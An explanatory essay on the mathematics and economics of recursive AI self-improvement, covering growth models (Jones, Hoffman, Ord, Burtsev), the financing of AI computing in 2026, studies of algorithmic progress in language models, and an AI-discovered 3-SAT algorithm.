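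Copies of an AI worker are interchangeable almost by definition. A trained model is a file, so its owner can store it cheaply and duplicate it quickly. But each copy needs a computer to run on, so the number of working copies can grow no faster than the supply of computing power unless each copy comes to need less of it. Extra workers also bring diminishing returns. Yudkowsky remarks in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because some steps have to wait for others.

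These resources form a cycle only together. Money buys computing power, computing power runs AI workers, and AI workers earn money. If the workers also improve the software they run on, each dollar of computing power supports more or better workers in the next cycle.

### An AI that works to pay for its hardware

A small model by Ben Hoffman shows how this circuit might behave. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, considers an AI that can spend its effort on earning money to buy hardware or on improving its own software. With S for software, H for hardware, I for intelligence and A for the share of effort that goes to software, the model is:

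growth of S = b × I × A

growth of H = c × I × (1 − A)

I = Sᵅ × Hᵝ

The constants b and c are the amounts of software and hardware that a unit of effort adds. The exponents α and β are the elasticities of intelligence with respect to software and hardware.

Intelligence grows fastest when the share of effort devoted to software is α/(α + β). If both exponents are 0.5, the AI should divide its effort equally. If software has an exponent of 0.6 and hardware 0.2, three quarters should go to software. In Hoffman's approximation, the split stays the same when hardware gets cheaper or the AI's work earns more, although the AI ends up with more hardware for each unit of software.

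The kind of growth depends on the sum of the exponents. Suppose the AI doubles both its software and its hardware. If the exponents add up to 1, its intelligence also doubles, so the next doubling takes as long as the last and growth is exponential. If they add up to 0.8, intelligence rises by only 74 per cent, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If they add up to 1.2, intelligence rises by 130 per cent, each doubling takes less time, and intelligence in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date.

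The equations also show why an AI gains less by reinvesting only in hardware. Suppose both exponents are 0.5 and the AI puts all its effort into earning money for hardware, never improving its software. Each doubling of its hardware then raises its intelligence by only 41 per cent, so its percentage growth falls over time. If it reinvested in both hardware and software, its intelligence would grow exponentially.

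This matters because Hoffman assumes that hardware is for sale and better algorithms are not, which is roughly the situation when rival companies keep their methods secret. If the AI's owners borrow, the money buys hardware, and the AI can shift its own effort towards software to keep the two in balance. With equal exponents, that works until borrowed resources make up half of the total. By then the AI is working only on software, and further borrowing buys more hardware than its algorithms can use well.

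Hoffman makes some generous assumptions: an hour of effort always improves the software by the same amount, however many improvements the AI has already found; hardware never wears out; and the AI can always sell more of its work without lowering the price. If any of these were false, growth would be slower than the exponents indicate.

### Who paid for the computers of 2026

An AI company closes the cycle from money to computing power and back when its earnings from one round pay for the next. In 2026, one of the two best-known AI companies was much closer to doing this than the other.

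Anthropic's customers covered the cost of the computers it was already using. In the first half of the year, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. That spending was 55 per cent of revenue, down from 201 per cent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that by the third quarter, the company earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing.

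The next round is much larger. Hindustan Times puts Anthropic's commitments since the end of 2025 at $417 billion over periods of up to 20 years, or about six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The money for them comes more from investors than from past profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public. The sale brought in over $100 billion more. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. Investors are therefore funding the expansion of a loop that Anthropic still has to complete in the laboratory.

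OpenAI depended on investors even for its current costs. In 2026 it expected to take in $35 billion from customers and burn another $45 billion in cash, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). It forecast that revenue would triple in 2027 but that it would still burn $40 billion. Investors had given it $122 billion in March, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI går back 45 miljarder dollar* (2026), yet by December it was struggling to raise $20 billion.

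Most of the machines belong to neither company. Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle operate 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026) reports that in July the bank Goldman Sachs expected these five to invest about $750 billion during 2026, earn about $778 billion in cash from their operations, and borrow an amount equal to a third of the investment. The cash from operations would roughly cover the investment, but much of it comes from advertising, online shopping and older cloud services. Those businesses would exist without any AI self-improvement, so their cash also comes from outside the loop.

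The gap widened in the autumn. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*). Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in. Across the economy, companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) takes that figure from a report by the US Federal Reserve, which also warned about "circular financing".

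In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its own customer. Amazon, for example, has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing power by 2036. This is not a cycle in Yudkowsky's sense, because ten dollars that go from Amazon to Anthropic and back are still ten dollars. The sum grows only if customers outside the arrangement pay for what the computers produce.

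The loop won't necessarily fail because it relies on outside finance. A saver can sensibly borrow at 4 per cent to buy a bond that pays 5, and a new industry usually has to build before it can sell. But the return has to stay above the interest rate on the loan, and borrowing was getting more expensive. The average yield on the five companies' bonds due in 2035 rose from 4.75 to 5.7 per cent in the year to August, according to Mint. In February, investors offered nearly five dollars for every dollar of bonds that these companies sold, but by July they offered less than two, CNA reports.

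Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, is more optimistic about how long the borrowing will last. Brill manages bond funds that may hold this debt, and expects the large data-centre companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and become positive again by 2029. That forecast assumes investment grows more slowly while earnings keep rising. If the companies kept expanding at the current rate, they would need to borrow for longer.

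## Growth when improvements get harder and each round takes time

An AI lab can't count on a fixed return as a bondholder can, because it tends to find the easy improvements first. It also has to wait while it designs, trains and tests each new system. Economists have studied the first problem since the 1990s, and many models of AI self-improvement now borrow their equation.

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) responded to a problem with many growth models of the time, which implied that an economy with a larger research effort would grow faster. The record of the industrialised countries didn't fit this prediction. In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on the rate of population growth, among other things, but not on population size.

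### The Jones equation

Suppose first that every researcher raises the level of technology, A, by a fixed percentage a year. With L researchers, the speed at which A rises is:

dA/dt = δ × L × A

Here δ is the productivity of one researcher. Doubling the number of researchers would double the percentage growth rate, which is the prediction that failed.

The Jones equation makes two corrections. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. The equation therefore raises L to a power, λ, which is usually at most 1. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers achieve 74 per cent more. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances. A second number, β, measures how quickly. With ^ for "to the power of", the equation becomes:

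dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the staff is fixed, each doubling of A cuts this rate by 29 per cent. A keeps rising indefinitely, but each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, so growth is slower than exponential.

A grows at a steady rate only if the research staff, L, keeps growing too. The two corrections cancel out when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, for example, a research staff that grows by 5 per cent a year raises A by 8 per cent a year. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Here r is 1.6, which means that A doubles 1.6 times each time cumulative research effort doubles.

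This also suggests estimating r from history by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that this estimate is exact only while technology grows at a constant percentage rate. They don't expect the rate to stay constant if AI self-improvement takes off, so a value of r estimated from the past may not hold in the future.

### When AI does the research

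Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour no longer depends on hiring. It equals the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which A now stands for. If better algorithms halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Replacing L with C × A gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent is 1 + λ − β. When A is higher, there are more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but the easier ideas have already been found, which subtracts β. If computing power stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1.

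If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 19 per cent less time than the last. If β is 1 instead, r falls to 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 per cent more time than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates from AI research that imply each doubling would take about 24 per cent less time than the last.

In a toy model from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the doublings instead need 2, 3, 4.5 papers and so on, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Each doubling needs more papers than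 the last in both cases, but progress accelerates only if that number grows by less than a factor of two each time, because the number of researchers doubles.

Progress can be fast even as it fizzles out. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

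The value of r alone also does not determine how quickly growth accelerates. For example, r is 1.5 both when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4 and when λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6. But the growth exponent is 1.2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, so after ten doublings the growth rate has risen fourfold in the first and eightfold in the second.

Some papers use r for the growth exponent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls it γ and keeps r for λ/β. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the condition for accelerating growth as φ + λ > 1, where φ is 1 − β, but they find a much stricter condition if AI labour can't substitute for the computing power that experiments need. Growth starts to accelerate at 1 on all these measures, so the mix-up is easy to miss. But if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.2, λ/β is 4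 and the growth exponent is only 1.6. If r means λ/β, a value of 0 means that research achieves nothing, but if r means the growth exponent, it means that A grows linearly.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes AI researchers that become cheaper to run but not more intelligent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

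*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. Its model has separate returns for efficiency and capability, and growth accelerates only if both are above 1. If this is right, an estimate of r based on efficiency alone can show only that one of the two requirements is met.

The equation also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. For that reason, Epoch AI's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions whether past growth rates can predict growth after automation. A lab with a million AI researchers may run out of work that they can do in parallel. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. The equation is therefore more reliable for the first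 few doublings after full automation than for much later ones.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the Jones equation with AI labour, any growth exponent above 1 takes A to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, works out when. If A starts at 1, initially grows at a rate of 1 per year and has a growth exponent of (n + 1)/n, then after t years:

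A = (n / (n − t))^n

This becomes infinite after one year with an exponent of 2, ten years with 1.1, and a hundred years with 1.01. A small error in the exponent can therefore move the date by decades.

Economists still use such models to estimate when a singularity would occur. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, and got a singularity within six years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model with a singularity can still be useful if it fits growth over a long period before it breaks down.

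Ord objects that these models treat all growth faster than exponential as if it led to a singularity. When each doubling takes half as long as the last, as it did for Yudkowsky's engineers who ran on their own chips, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the doublings instead take 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they still get faster without limit, so growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But the first ten take 2.9 months, the first hundred 5.2 and the first thousand 7.5. The total time has no upper limit, so A is finite at every date.

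The equation dA/dt = A × log A produces growth of roughly this second kind. The equation could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord concedes that this case is narrow and could easily fail to hold if researchers duplicated work or new ideas became harder to find. The case becomes much less narrow once the model includes the time each round takes.

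### Generation time

The equations so far treat feedback as continuous, as if every discovery immediately improved the researchers who made it. In practice, an AI system has to find an improvement, and developers have to build it into a system that can find the next one. The time this cycle takes, called the generation time, can be months for AI, compared with an average of about a tenth of a second in Fermi's reactor.

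Because A is still finite after any finite number of rounds, it can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. Ord's theorem says that growth has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
- A eventually passes every finite level.

Greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose A starts at 10 and each round multiplies it by 2^A. A is 10,240 after one round and has more than 3,000 digits after the second. If the rounds take 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/3 month and so on, there is still no singularity, because their total time grows without limit.

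Suppose instead that round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 months, and that A gains only 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The gains shrink, but their sum grows without limit, while all the rounds together take about 100 months, so this far weaker process does reach a singularity.

Doubling time can't replace generation time here. If each round takes a month but produces a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without a singularity.

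### A floor under the rounds

Ord's example from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) follows the same pattern as Yudkowsky's engineers. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, then one year, then half a year, and so on. The rounds add up to four years, by which time the computers in the model are infinitely fast.

But suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The table shows both versions, with times in months.

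| Round | Length, no floor | Time elapsed, no floor | Length, with floor | Time elapsed, with floor | Computer speed at end of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 | 32 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.375 | 47.625 | 3 | 54 | 128 |

With the floor, computers are 32 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast. From month 42, their speed doubles every three months, which is steady exponential growth of 16-fold a year. If each round instead added a fixed amount of speed, growth would eventually become linear. If each three-month round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential, but speed could never become infinite.

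The training run is the most obvious candidate for what sets the minimum time per round of AI software improvement. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more, and say there is no direct evidence on how much this would hold back an intelligence explosion. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, which takes less time.

Forethought argues that training runs could keep getting shorter. If the first takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of them fit into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they fit into eight months. But the more of an efficiency gain a lab uses to shorten training, the less it has left for training a larger model. In Forethought's example, a lab splits a 30-fold gain into training three times as fast and a tenfold gain for the model itself. Shorter rounds therefore bring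 smaller improvements, and r has to stay above 1 despite this.

Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum. Some loops can take seconds, such as an AI agent redesigning the software that connects it to its tools. But such a loop improves only a small part of the system, so its gains would probably run out unless the underlying model also improved. Improving training methods takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

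On this view, an intelligence explosion might begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth would accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, become exponential again at a much faster rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off as A approached some limit. This pattern would not make the explosion safe. Ord notes that running research at ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress each year, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

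### What a finite record can show

The two versions in the table are identical for the first 45 months. Each doubling in that period takes half as long as the one before, and no one could tell from measuring those rounds whether a floor lay ahead. Ord concludes more generally that returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the growth equation. Growth can speed up or slow down at a later stage.

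An r above 1 is evidence of acceleration over the range where researchers measured it, and Ord accepts it as some evidence for a singularity. But it can't settle the question, because whether growth is singular depends on all future rounds. Ord suggests also tracking how the returns change and how far generation times can fall, and proposes that governments might require leading labs to report the latter. The choice of how to measure intelligence is a further complication.

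For most practical purposes, whether the growth curve leads to infinity matters less than this conclusion might suggest, because a 1,000-fold gain in a year would have much the same consequences either way. Measurements of r and generation time are also most informative about the next few rounds.

### How much one improvement brings back

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to a small gain as it passes round the loop. The answer depends on a factor called R_AI, which plays the same part as the multiplication factor k in a cascade or a reactor:

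R_AI = χ × a / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of AI research. The term χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. The last term, σ, is how much harder further progress becomes, which Burtsev calls hardening.

Suppose an AI system becomes 1 per cent more capable, which could make later research 2 per cent more productive. People can't test all the system's ideas, so half of that benefit is lost and productivity rises by 1 per cent. The advance also uses up some easy ideas, which lowers productivity by 0.8 per cent. R_AI is then 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and gains grow from round to round. If only a third of the benefit got through, R_AI would be about 0.83, and gains would fade from round to round.

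In the Jones equation with AI labour, a corresponds to λ and σ to β. If there are no losses, R_AI therefore equals r. Burtsev's version shows more clearly how a lab could raise the factor without changing its AI, for instance by testing the AI's proposals more efficiently. People can also remain part of the process, as long as they don't delay or discard too many useful results.

In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or computing power speeds up progress without changing R_AI. A well-funded lab could therefore advance quickly with R_AI below 1, while a slower lab is already above 1. Crossing that threshold would also be hard to notice, because gains amplify very slowly at first.

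The delay before an improvement feeds back into research limits how fast gains can amplify, though it doesn't change the threshold. A small gain can grow by at most a factor of R_AI in each period of delay. If R_AI is 1.25 and the delay is six months, the limit is about 56 per cent a year, however many researchers or chips the lab adds. Only a shorter delay or a higher R_AI would raise it.

Amplification can stop altogether as improvements get harder. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets harder without bound as capability nears it, so R_AI eventually falls below 1. A new approach could raise the limit and start another burst. The table shows five simulations that differ only in the recursive gain. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, halfway to the limit, and artificial superintelligence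 (ASI) four fifths of the way. The peak values follow from the model's formula.

| Recursive gain, a | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and there are no direct estimates of the recursive gain. The comparison still shows that feedback brings ASI forward by about 22 years even when R_AI is far below 1. With a gain of 3, R_AI exceeds 1 only briefly and falls back below it well before AGI, but the resulting lead remains.

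### Sharing improvements

Several organisations can cross the threshold together even if none of them would alone. Suppose two labs each have an R_AI of 0.8, so a gain in either would fade if it stayed there. Each unit of gain at one lab also produces 0.3 units at the other. A gain of 1 at the first lab then leads to gains of 0.8 there and 0.3 at the second, or 1.1 in total. In the next round, the first lab gains 0.73 and the second 0.48, for a total of 1.21. The total grows by 10 per cent a round.

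Burtsev calculates this combined factor for any number of organisations, accounting for how much each passes to the others. In one simulation, three organisations that share a great deal take 2.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. In another, three closed labs take 6.1 years, even though the leading one starts exactly at the threshold and all of them put in more research effort than the organisations that share. In a third, competing blocs put in the most effort and reach AGI first, but then take about 4.4 years to reach ASI because improvements spread more slowly between them.

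These results also depend on invented values. Sharing helps only when the organisations make different improvements, since a lab gains nothing from receiving one it has already made. Leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, but ideas still spread through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. Measuring R_AI at each company separately would miss what this spread contributes to the loop.

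## Whether many irregular improvements add up to a steady rate

Real improvements are one-off events, although the growth equations treat them as a smooth flow. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* still suggests that if improvements trigger others regularly enough, an observer could "stand a long way back from the AI" and ask what its average multiplication factor is.

To calculate that average, the observer needs a way to count discoveries. Unlike neutrons, discoveries differ so much that, as Yudkowsky notes, it is hard to find a common unit for them. A simple count would give a minor bug fix the same weight as the Transformer. AI researchers often use computing power as the unit instead. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, it counts as a twofold improvement.

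### When averaging works

In the branching model with k = 1.1, each improvement is relevant to five problems and opens each one with probability 0.22. The number of new improvements it leads to has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 0.93. If N improvements succeed or fail independently, they lead to 1.1 × N new ones on average, but the standard deviation of the total is only 0.93 × √N. As a share of the average, the variation is therefore:

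0.93 × √N / (1.1 × N) ≈ 0.84 / √N

For 10 improvements this is 27 per cent, and for 10,000 it is under 1 per cent.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of improvements open 110 problems each and the rest open none. The average is still 1.1, but the variation is much larger, at about 9.95 / √N.

| Improvements this round | Variation if each may open up to 5 problems | Variation if 1 per cent open 110 each |
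|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 315% |
| 100 | 8% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 1% |

If 100 improvements follow the right-hand column, the next round brings 0, 110, 220 or a larger multiple of 110. There is a 37 per cent chance that it brings none, which would end the process. A forecaster needs about 140 times as many improvements to predict this process as accurately as the one with five problems.

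In both columns, 100 times as many improvements make a forecast ten times as accurate. It takes about 1,000 times as many if improvements have no maximum size and the chance of one larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5. An AI company that runs thousands of experiments a week can therefore still make unpredictable progress if most of that progress comes from a handful of them.

### When improvements succeed or fail together

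The calculation also assumes that improvements vary independently. Suppose instead that all problems get easier or harder together, perhaps because the computing power available for experiments varies. In half the rounds every problem opens with probability 0.17, and in the other half with probability 0.27. Then k is either 0.85 or 1.35. The average is still 1.1, but the size of the next round varies by about 23 per cent even with a million improvements, because the change in probability affects every problem at once.

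Compounding also slows when good or bad luck affects all the improvements in a round at once. Suppose k, the factor by which the number of improvements multiplies each round, is equally likely to be 0.85 or 1.35. Its average is 1.1, but a bad round and a good round together multiply the number by about 1.15, which is growth of 7 per cent a round, not 10. If k is instead equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.7, the average is still 1.1, but a bad round and a good round together multiply the number by 0.85, so a typical process shrinks by about 8 per cent a round. The average over all possible runs still grows, but only because of a few very lucky runs. An average k above 1 therefore does not guarantee growth when these shared swings are large.

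Successes and failures in AI research are often correlated, because competing labs buy similar chips and build on similar designs, and thousands of copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots.

### Small steps or large ones

Hanson has long argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small gains, and little from famous breakthroughs. He expects the same of AI, because a broadly capable system needs many different tools and a lot of detailed knowledge. If he is right, no team is likely to find a single idea that puts it far ahead of the others, and total progress should be fairly steady.

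Yudkowsky's reply relies on insights such as calculus. Eight days after he suggested looking for an average multiplication factor, k, he wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that he did not believe any mathematics could quantitatively predict the course of a very fast takeoff. He thought real progress would include "discrete jumps, bottlenecks, bonanzas, insights". The two statements are compatible because an average k could indicate whether improvements sustain themselves and still be nearly useless for predicting next month's improvements.

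Later results did not settle the matter. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level purely by playing against itself. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that one simple design could replace many hand-built parts. Hanson answered that a program for a single board game is weak evidence about how many parts broad competence requires.

A few large improvements can account for most of the value even when most improvements are small. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 improvements each raise efficiency by 0.1 per cent, and the other ten each double it. Together, the small ones raise efficiency about 2.7-fold, while the large ones raise it 1,024-fold. Hanson's claim is about value, so showing that most improvements are small isn't enough to support it.

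Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different case for smooth progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that because many people are trying to build useful AI, someone will probably build a system that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds an excellent one, and the mediocre system will have had large effects by then. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He did not think human evolution was a good counterexample, because chimpanzees were not being selected for skill with technology. AI developers aim for useful abilities throughout, so they are less likely to miss a large gain until late in development.

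This argument is compatible with ideas that eventually bring large gains, as long as their first versions are weak. It is less reassuring if developers can't recognise an important idea while its benefits are still small.

### What made language models cheaper to train

Language models seemed at first to have improved at a steady rate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of past models and estimated that algorithmic efficiency had doubled about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They also checked whether new methods had changed the scaling exponents, which describe how quickly a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. The effect looked negligible, so they left it out of their main statistical model.

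*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. The researchers took a small modern Transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, but the measured gain from the combined changes was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying separate savings in computing power may not give the true total, because two improvements can save some of the same work.

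Next they trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy performance target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. By contrast, a Transformer without most of the refinements made since 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

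Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, they are easiest to compare in doublings.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 |

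Two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the doublings. The second, Chinchilla scaling, was a new rule for dividing computing power between model size and the amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with rare design changes separated by long periods of refinement.

The smooth trend may have come from growth in computing power rather than from the algorithms. Computing budgets grew about fourfold a year, and each increase made the Transformer's advantage larger even if nobody discovered anything new. This partly reconciles Yudkowsky's view with Christiano's, since one large idea can have a gradual effect when developers scale it up gradually. But if a lab that already has enormous computing power finds another such idea, it could get most of the gain at once.

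The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. Suppose developers build ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant at twice the baseline when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Any multiplication factor or value of r calculated from such a series therefore depends on the baseline too.

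These results are discouraging for a self-improvement loop on fixed hardware. At a small scale of 10¹⁶ calculations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales, but suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, researchers might look for different kinds of improvements, and past progress would then be a poor guide to what they could find.

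The figure of 352 is also an extrapolation far beyond the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and it is sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTM. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000, and better data or many small improvements that they did not test could explain the gap. The study stops at 2023, so it excludes the later shift to models that reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this shift was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, which would make it another large step.

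### How unevenly algorithms improve

Older studies of software in general found similar unevenness. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used textbooks and research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, each solving one kind of problem. Around half had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved enormously, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time method with one whose running time grew much more slowly as problems got larger. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had improved about as much as computer hardware or more.

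An average over the 113 families would describe few of them well. It might still be useful for work that drew on all of them equally, but AI training relies heavily on a few operations, so its progress depends on which families improve.

The returns to research, r, also seem to differ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared research effort with results for several kinds of software. Its estimates ranged from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish to about 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. If AI did all the research and the equation from the previous section held, progress would dwindle for Stockfish and accelerate sharply for the satisfiability programs. But research effort is hard to measure and such records are short, so some of the difference may be noise. The estimates also describe human researchers before 2025, who could not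 hand much of the work to AI.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how far a single large advance by AI can spread. The first concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, with up to three variables in each condition. The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. A computer can try all 2ⁿ choices, and for decades most work on the subject relied on the assumption, known as the exponential time hypothesis, that the time needed had to grow exponentially with n.

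In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow covered the news in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post on the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). On his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gave the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The saving grows extremely slowly, since even with no hidden constants and logarithms to base 2, n would have to reach 2¹⁰⁰ before the exponent fell to a tenth of n.

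The 3-SAT speed-up immediately made some other problems faster to solve. Computer scientists often solve one problem by translating it into another, which they call a reduction. If translating a problem into 3-SAT takes only about as many variables as the original problem has parts, the speed-up carries over. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover, the problem of finding a small set of points in a network that touches every link, among those that benefit.

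The same paper describes problems that don't benefit this way, mostly because the points in the solution must form a connected network. The natural translation of these problems needs about n × log n variables. The extra factor of log n outweighs the √log n that the new algorithm saves, and the paper's researchers know of no better translation.

The most general consequence faced a similar obstacle. A nondeterministic Turing machine is an idealised computer that can guess the right choice at every step. An ordinary computer can imitate t of its steps by trying all the guesses, which takes exponential time. Translating those t steps into 3-SAT in the standard way produces a formula with about t × log t variables, so solving it with the new algorithm would be slower than trying every guess.

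Within weeks, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) found a way round this in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. They divided the machine's run into short periods and its memory into blocks, so that the machine moves between blocks only at the end of a period. They then listed every possible pattern of such moves and wrote a separate logical problem for each. Each problem has only about t variables, and there are few enough patterns to try them all. The saving for 3-SAT therefore extends to every problem of this kind. In the branching model, the 3-SAT algorithm made this extension possible, but it still took another idea from two people.

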